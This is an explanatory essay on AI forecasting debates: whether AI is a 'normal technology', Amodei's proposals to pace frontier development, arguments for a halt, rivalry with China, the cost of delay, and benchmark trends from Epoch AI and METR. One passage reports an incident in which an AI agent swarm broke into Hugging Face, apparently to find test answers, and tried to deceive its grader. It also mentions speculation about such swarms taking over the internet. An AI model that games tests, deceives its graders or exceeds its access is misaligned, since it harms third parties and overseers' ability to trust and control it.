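The agents first proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats to the findings instead of redesigning the experiments. A second system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

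Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. The scores were so low that bias probably doesn't explain them, but it is less clear how long the weaknesses will last. Developers could probably train agents to use their budget and respect a page limit. Knowing when evidence is good enough to abandon an idea seems harder to teach. The results are better evidence about AI in the summer of 2026 than about AI over the next few years, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.

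In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to make fast progress on tasks where a computer can check success, such as making an existing model cheaper to run. They doubt that this alone would cause explosive growth, but they would expect dramatic gains if the remaining obstacles to automated research prove easy to remove.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. Narayanan is more open to the possibility in his 2026 AI as Normal Technology talk, where he calls it achievable in the lab. He now defends the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the link between AI and past technologies.

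He also argues that the term covers very different achievements. A company might let a model suggest thousands of small changes to its successor and keep the ones that work. That would fall far short of replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas improve AI. He thinks even replacing that creativity would not transform the economy at once. Medicines designed by a superhuman AI would still have to go through clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

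Part of Narayanan's case is that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to verify, and he calls creativity the epitome of a task whose results are not. But creative work can be easy to verify. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, even when finding the proof took a completely new idea. Training on checkable problems might therefore teach more creativity than he expects.

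In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a new research organisation that will study both AI's self-improvement and its spread. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of transformation more than AI capability does. They do not extend this expectation to crime. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that an attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a company.

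### The reply, and what both sides accept

The strongest point in the AI Futures Project's reply is that AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and can adopt a new model immediately. The barriers that slow adoption in a hospital therefore hardly exist in AI companies, where an acceleration would begin. The AI Futures Project expects the resulting superintelligence to help overcome barriers elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think those barriers are largely external to AI and that a better technical design therefore could not remove them.

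The reply also denies that learning from the real world has to be slow. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the decades that self-driving cars needed may reflect inefficient learning more than a law of nature. Although this comparison leaves out the sixteen years teenagers have already spent learning how objects and people move, it does show that the time AI needs today is not a fixed limit. But better learning would not shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for years.

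Gradual progress can still be fast. The AI Futures Project also expects continuous progress, but points out that it could be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest. The online essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

The two camps turned out to agree on more than they expected. In November 2025 they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as systems that can do virtually everything people can, including learning and adapting to new situations, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over can probably move to other tasks, and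 automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck.

They also agree that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal, because it would move to the new tasks more easily than people could. In the weak-links model, it would take over group B. The *AI 2027* team thought strong AGI was more likely than not to arrive within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build such a system in a lab, because they think it would need long experience of the outside world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

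### What would count against the gradual view

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is consistent with very strong benchmark results. Both sides of the Asterisk statement thought a single AI system might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also said they would not be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

The statement says that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Recursive self-improvement would be weaker evidence against the view, but its proponents accept in their AI as Normal Technology newsletter that it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

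The original Knight First Amendment Institute essay also makes two narrower predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor believe humans are already close to the best possible performance at both. A clear and lasting AI lead would undermine their claim that few intellectual tasks resemble chess, where computers far outperform people. But the result will be easy to dispute, because they let the human forecasters use simple automated tools and, as they admit, have not settled how large a lead would count.

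Evidence about use bears more directly on the thesis that AI will spread gradually. People who hold this view would look at how long people use AI and what for, rather than how many have tried a chatbot. It would count heavily against their view if hospitals and courts handed serious decisions over to AI within a few years, or if large firms reorganised around AI in five years instead of several decades.

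They decline to describe 2035 or 2045, arguing that such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. This makes their view harder to test at the dates when the two sides differ most. They do predict that the world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025.

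## The case for slowing down on purpose, and the replies

Whichever forecast is right, people can still ask whether to change the pace. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, began asking this after hearing Ray Kurzweil predict in 1998 that people would merge with robots or become them. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 and concluded that humanity should give up some kinds of research.

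Joy worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule). Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a robot or germ that copies itself can multiply out of control. Building a nuclear weapon also takes rare materials and secret information, which governments can guard. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, so that a small group could cause mass destruction. A friend who designed supercomputers told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy was not reassured. He thought a series of small, sensible advances could still add up to great danger.

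He considered building defences, such as an artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines, but judged them at least as dangerous as the threat. That left "relinquishment", or limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge, as the United States had done when it gave up biological weapons. He admitted this would be hard to verify, because the same research has harmless commercial uses. A reply on the futurist website Extropy.org, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called the idea unrealistic.

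Joy expected molecule-building machines within about 20 years, but nobody has built them. His argument fits AI better, because anyone who has a finished model can copy it and nobody can recall a published one. The fit is only partial, though, because training a frontier model still takes data centres full of scarce chips, which governments can control.

### Amodei's argument for pacing

In January 2026 Amodei thought that slowing AI was essentially impossible, because autocracies would continue developing it if democracies slowed down. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) describes Amodei's essay of 12 September, which calls for slowing AI development, as a change of course. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter calling for an international effort to pace AI, according to The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders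 Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. The other is an incident that July. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model when a swarm of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to look for answers to the test. The agents also tried to deceive the program grading them.

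The incident did little damage, but Amodei fears that a swarm that is equally misaligned and more capable could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wants to slow capability gains so that alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend, can catch up.

The case for slowing down assumes that safety research needs time more than it needs better AI. If new models speed up safety research as much as other work, slowing them down would gain little. Amodei answers that researchers already have plenty to study. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes an extra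 year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

He proposes three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety promises. Bank supervisors already work this way.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would have to help, because competition law may forbid such agreements.
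3. Democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for a deal with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also thinks companies that obey that law should still be liable for harm they carelessly cause.

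The speed limit is the most specific proposal. For 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. People would have time to study each model before it helped build another. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety research.

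A fixed wait would keep the time between improvements in the feedback loop from shrinking towards zero. If each model helps to build its successor, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. But the rule would not limit how much better each model is than the last, and somebody would have to decide which models count as new and as frontier. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he prefers "pacing" to "pause".

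Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back what they had developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Delaying releases would give the public some protection from misuse, but it would not slow the feedback loop, because companies can still use an unreleased model to help build its successor.

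### The case for a halt

Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes further than Amodei's plan, under which development continues while evaluators look for problems. The statement reverses the burden of proof by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It would still allow less powerful AI. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI.

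In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban that also covers the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms. They consider disaster almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present knowledge. If they are right, a delay of a year or two would achieve very little.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who also wants more caution than Amodei, complains in his newsletter thezvi that Amodei asserts, without explaining why, that careful companies can make the risk very small. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. The answer matters because governments should try hard to negotiate a treaty if the only obstacle is that others would not stop, but not if a halt would be wrong even if everyone joined.

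### Rivalry with China

President Donald Trump rejected the September proposal, called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that whoever wins AI wins. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. The investor Marc Andreessen had made the same argument earlier. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him calling Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

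If the winner would gain a permanent advantage, even a small chance of losing the lead could outweigh a moderate gain in safety. But it also matters how much a slowdown would shrink the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies closely. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy techniques that have already worked and benefit from leaks, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' compute or their use of AI in research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

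If China instead kept up its present pace, the United States could delay its own progress by only six or seven months before losing the lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would therefore require Chinese agreement, a Chinese slowdown of the kind ChinaTalk expects, or measures that widen the lead.

Amodei does want to widen it, with tighter controls on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft. That makes agreement harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

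The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of this problem from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. Two rivals decide whether to race or pause. Depending on the size of the prize, the gap between them and the damage from losing control, both may race, both may pause, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. The leader may also pause while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, a greater fear of catastrophe stops the follower from sprinting, but cutting its supply of chips does not. Sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing might therefore do more for an agreement than export controls, although the controls could still give the leader more time.

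Any agreement would also need verification. Satellites could count missiles for the Soviet-American arms treaties, but The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The Dossier argues that a pact with China would therefore slow only the United States. Evaluators inside Chinese companies could see much more than a satellite, but China would have to let them in and leave them free to report what they found.

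### Who would gain power

Other critics worry about who would control the pace. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could stop it. According to Freedom Bunker, he also expects the leading laboratories, which can afford large legal teams, to write the rules and shut out newcomers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a similar argument and adds that regulation could suppress open-source models, which anyone can download and modify and which may be the biggest long-term threat to Anthropic's business.

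In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht worries more about the state. He expects governments to take control of frontier AI because the security risks are real, and fears that this control could end up with intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, began criticising Amodei well before the call for a slowdown. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he accused Amodei of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. Huang argued that developing AI safely means developing it in the open. Openness lets outsiders find faults, but a company that has published a model cannot withdraw every copy when someone finds a fault.

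These objections are more about how to design a slowdown than whether to have one. For example, a rule that covers only the most capable models would spare most start-ups, though it would still burden any that caught up with the leaders.

Critics also suspect the motives of those calling for a slowdown. After Anthropic suggested a temporary one in June 2026, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks mocked the company for warning about catastrophe while racing ahead. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* also quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called the suggestion "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* suggests that any market leader would want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but says Anthropic's leaders seem sincere because they have worried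 about uncontrolled AI for years.

Marcus's charge is weaker now that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which sets it back in such a close race. Opponents of slowing down have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies race to buy, and Transformer describes how technology companies have used the rivalry with China to resist regulation since 2018. Motives matter most where outsiders have to take a company's word, such as on how much AI speeds up its research. Evaluators embedded in the companies would help check such claims if they were independent, but The American Conservative doubts they would be.

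### What a year's delay costs and gains

The most direct harm from delay is that people die waiting for treatments that AI might have discovered. Amodei feels this himself, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

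A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the chance that superintelligence leads to disaster if it arrives now, and count a disaster as worth nothing. Suppose that a year's delay lowers this chance by $d$ but costs a share $c$ of the value of a good outcome. Waiting is better if

$$(1-p+d)(1-c) > 1-p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d > \frac{c\,(1-p)}{1-c}.$$

When $p$ and $c$ are small, the right-hand side is close to $c$. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than the share of value lost by waiting that year.

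People can reasonably choose very different values for $c$. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year (170,000 people a day), so $c$ is roughly 0.75% if AI would soon prevent nearly all deaths and only people alive today count. Bostrom's model implies about 2.5%, because everyone in it has the same yearly risk of death and an average of 40 years left to live. Somebody who cares equally about future generations and expects civilisation to last a million years might set $c$ at one millionth. The table assumes a 10% chance of disaster without delay.

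| Chance of disaster after a year's delay | Year costs 2.5% | Year costs 0.75% | Year costs one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | Go ahead | Go ahead | Wait |
| 9% | Go ahead | Wait | Wait |
| 5% | Wait | Wait | Wait |

Two people can therefore agree about the danger, and about how much a year of safety work would reduce it, but still disagree about waiting. The gradual view gives another reason to think we would lose little by waiting. If hospitals and firms need decades to make full use of today's models, they can keep benefiting from them while the frontier advances more slowly.

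Bostrom extends the calculation to delays of any length. If superintelligence would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately increases expected lifespan as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%, since $(1-0.97)\times 1{,}400$ is still slightly more than 40. If it would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. The choice is rarely between now and never, however, so *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also calculates the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress:

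| Yearly reduction in remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless when safety progress is very slow, unless the starting risk is extreme, and further waiting soon becomes unnecessary when progress is very fast. The model's recommended delays also leave a great deal of danger. In the 10% row, they all end when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19%, because by then another year of waiting would lose more through ordinary deaths than it would gain through safety work.

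Valuing the near future more highly changes some of these answers. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the optimal delay in the model is zero, but it rises to 29 years if people value each year of life 3% less than the year before.

The biggest assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that only people alive today count. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that this view is correct. His earlier work showed that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. The paper's numbers are therefore a poor argument against slowing down for anyone who cares about future generations, but they do show that delay would seriously harm people who are old or ill now.

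Bostrom also considers when to pause. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the dangerous system itself, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then wait months or a few years before deploying it widely. Amodei wants to slow down earlier, but his 60-to-90-day wait similarly gives people time with a finished model before it helps build a more powerful one.

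A badly designed pause could make things worse. Bostrom warns that pausing too early may leave people unwilling to pause again when it matters, and that an exemption for national security could push research into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly afterwards, giving society less time to adapt than steady progress would.

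## How fast AI has improved, and how forecasts have fared

Amodei's call for a slowdown rests partly on the claim that AI began to advance much faster in the summer of 2026. Public measurements show one clear acceleration, but it came in 2024. A second is harder to establish because long tasks have become difficult to measure and some of the evidence concerns unreleased models.

### The acceleration of 2024

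In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks and an index of results on WeirdML. For each measure it tried eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola.

A flexible enough curve can fit any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to only the early AI models and tested it on those from the next six months. It then added one more model to the early group and repeated the test. It judged the curve with the smallest average error to be the best.

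On three of the four measures, two straight lines predicted scores best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, and those models' scores then rose two to three times as fast as other models' scores.

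Two straight lines would mean that progress changed speed once and then held steady. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well, and those would mean that progress is still accelerating. Epoch AI could not determine which was right. The two possibilities give similar forecasts over two years but very different ones over ten.

The cause is also uncertain, because in the same few months companies gave models more computing time for each answer and used more reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries many solutions and is adjusted to favour the successful ones.

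WeirdML results showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted them best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

The exception matters because the other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming. A computer can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and AI companies have worked hard on them. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR did find exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons differed greatly. It also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when an automatic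 test scored it.

### Fourteen points a year

Epoch AI later found that the best reasoning models have gained 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. The record rose from 126 to 130 in the 15 months after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and from 150 to 162.5 in the ten months after GPT-5 appeared in August 2025. The first reasoning models also raised scores by almost five points at once, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

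The public index shows little sign of a further acceleration in 2026. No model released between mid-June and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's record-holder from 9 June, although the trend line rose by 2.5 points in that time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 (Jaeho Lee, Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), which is within the range the trend predicts for any date from June to early December. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method during 2026 (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so a one-point difference between an older score and a newer one means little.

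A single score can hide large differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics part of the index but only 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra's six-point gap equals about five months of progress at the current rate.

Frequent releases add to the impression of speed because many small steps can look faster than a few big ones. GPT-4 held the top position for about a year, but The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with each leader typically lasting seven weeks. Epoch AI's April study accounted for frequent releases by repeating its tests on the best score available each day, and reached the same broad conclusions.

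Claude Mythos Preview was the strongest apparent sign of a new acceleration. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos appeared to make six months of progress in two on Anthropic's version of the index. Outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch AI's version. Todd suspected Anthropic's version contained more coding and agent tasks, and thought Mythos was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. He proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were above trend. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were only slightly above it, by 1.6 points and half a point respectively.

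Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but that figure includes models the public cannot use. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from a step up at Mythos. Public benchmarks may therefore show an acceleration inside a company only several months after it begins.

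### Time horizons from minutes to a working week

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models. The doubling time over the whole period was similar, at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

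Some of this speed came from the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models, which made the trend steeper.

| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon on 170 tasks | Time horizon on 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 56 minutes | 1 hour |
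| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | | about 12 hours |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same ECI, but Opus 4.5 has a 50% longer time horizon. A forecaster who followed only ECI would therefore judge AI's improvement that autumn differently from one who followed only time horizons.

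METR was short of hard tasks by the time it tested Opus 4.6. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the other 26. For months it published no time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. This would distort the doubling time if the resulting error grew with task length.

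*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or one working week. The result comes from METR's November update, which uses longer tasks. The update also shows that the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can finish, measured by how long they take a person, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If it had kept doubling every seven months after GPT-5, the best model in November 2026 would have had a time horizon of about 16 hours.

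There was good reason to expect the pace to fall back, because companies could multiply the compute used for reinforcement learning quickly only while it was a small share of their spending. As of November, the doubling time had not returned to seven months. But 3.6 months is no shorter than METR's January estimate for the period since 2024, which suggests rapid exponential growth more than a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

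### What an hour on the scale means

METR's method assumes that every doubling of the human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Suppose a model has ability $\alpha$ and a task takes people time $t$. Its chance of success $p$ then follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t,$$

where $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption by letting the data determine how difficulty rises with task length. They found that tasks that take two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

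The flat stretch doesn't undermine the acceleration, even though the best models passed through it during 2024. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability without converting it into hours, the points almost matched METR's published trend. METR's line therefore seems to track ability well, though its labels in hours seem somewhat misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no guarantee that longer tasks will keep getting harder at the same rate. Another flat stretch could make the time horizon leap without much improvement in the model.

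They also found that when any of the 26 models they studied repeated a task, it got the same result every time in 83% of cases. If the results of the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that METR's tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. METR answers that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and that measuring 99% would take many more tasks, all of them very short. The tasks that models can complete at 80% success are certainly shorter than at 50%, though. Todd had estimated that Mythos would manage six-hour tasks at 80%, but it managed only about four hours.

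### An S-curve that levelled off too early

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data on 15 frontier models released up to November 2025 fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. If their curve is right, growth in AI capabilities stopped speeding up on 6 June 2025 and then began to slow.

The S-curve they used reaches exactly half its ceiling at the turning point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a time horizon of about an hour and a half in April 2025, and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes in August. The frontier was therefore at about two hours in June, which implies a ceiling of about four hours.

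The levelling-off predicted by the curve did not happen. Claude Opus 4.5 appeared five days after the last model in the data behind the curve and reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks. That result alone proved little because its margin of error was wide. But even the low end of the estimate for Opus 4.6 was five hours, and GPT-6 Astra's figure, a working week, is about ten times the curve's ceiling.

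The curve fitted past data well partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured errors. They minimised the squared error in the time horizon itself, so a 30-minute error for GPT-5 counted far more than a completely wrong estimate of GPT-4's time horizon of a few minutes, which hardly counted. METR uses the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

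Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning. They estimated that basic ability passed its turning point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR's November results contradict this model too, unless there was another breakthrough in the meantime, which Ge and colleagues said would keep progress going.

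Their mathematics is still useful. They proved that multiplying several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points gives roughly exponential growth until the last one turns. Smooth progress can therefore come from a series of methods that each level off. Kurzweil argued something similar about successive computer technologies, but he was confident that the next one would arrive on time, which their proof does not establish.

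### Real work lags behind the tests

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trends may be accurate for benchmarks but don't describe real work. Using evidence from inside AI companies, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Time horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The gap widened between June and October 2026 because performance on OpenAI's internal tasks improved more slowly than the extrapolations.

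Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a task, not experienced staff. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure himself to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Researchers probably give harder jobs to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. His figures are therefore better evidence of how useful AI is now than of how fast it is improving.

Epoch AI found a similar gap on a small scale. It gave six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In METR's November update, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task where no computer can check the answer.

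### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI has tended to pass difficult tests sooner than forecasters expected, but machines have tended to change working life later than predicted. For its 2014 report *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs*, the Pew Research Center asked 1,896 technology experts whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025, and 48% said yes. In 2025, American employers had roughly 20 million more people on their payrolls than in 2014. AI may have reduced hiring in some occupations, but the large net job loss that many of those experts feared had not happened by then.

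The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions in January 2018 and has scored it every year. He expected the next big idea in AI after deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts the large language models of 2023 as that idea. He was too cautious about driverless taxis, expecting that it would be 2032 or later before a service in a big American city could pick people up and drop them off anywhere in its service area. Waymo was offering something close to this by 2025.

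In surveys, AI researchers have mostly expected progress to be slower than it turned out to be. Respondents to a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues gave AI an even chance of writing good high-school essays by 2026, but chatbots were doing so by 2023. Long-range forecasts have also become earlier. In Grace's 2022 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, 2,778 researchers gave the same odds for 2047.

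Such dates depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' answer for when machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116, almost 70 years later than their answer for tasks. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that can do every task in a job can do the job. Large changes between surveys show that researchers' opinions have changed, but neither date deserves much confidence.

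Public forecasts also shifted toward earlier dates. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2020 the median forecast on the prediction website Metaculus put the first general AI system in 2062. The paper also cites a smaller survey from 2024, in which 63% of AI researchers expected artificial general intelligence within 20 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament compared AI specialists with "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and the specialists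 about 25%. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters' general skill did not make up for knowing less about AI.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress at first. When GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, tdo pointed out that it could complete 25-minute tasks 80% of the time, while the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve required four-hour tasks at that success rate by the end of the year. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, the best score was 75%, while the scenario's forecast for the end of that month was 85%. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and concluded that measured progress had been roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, although most of the events it described were on schedule.

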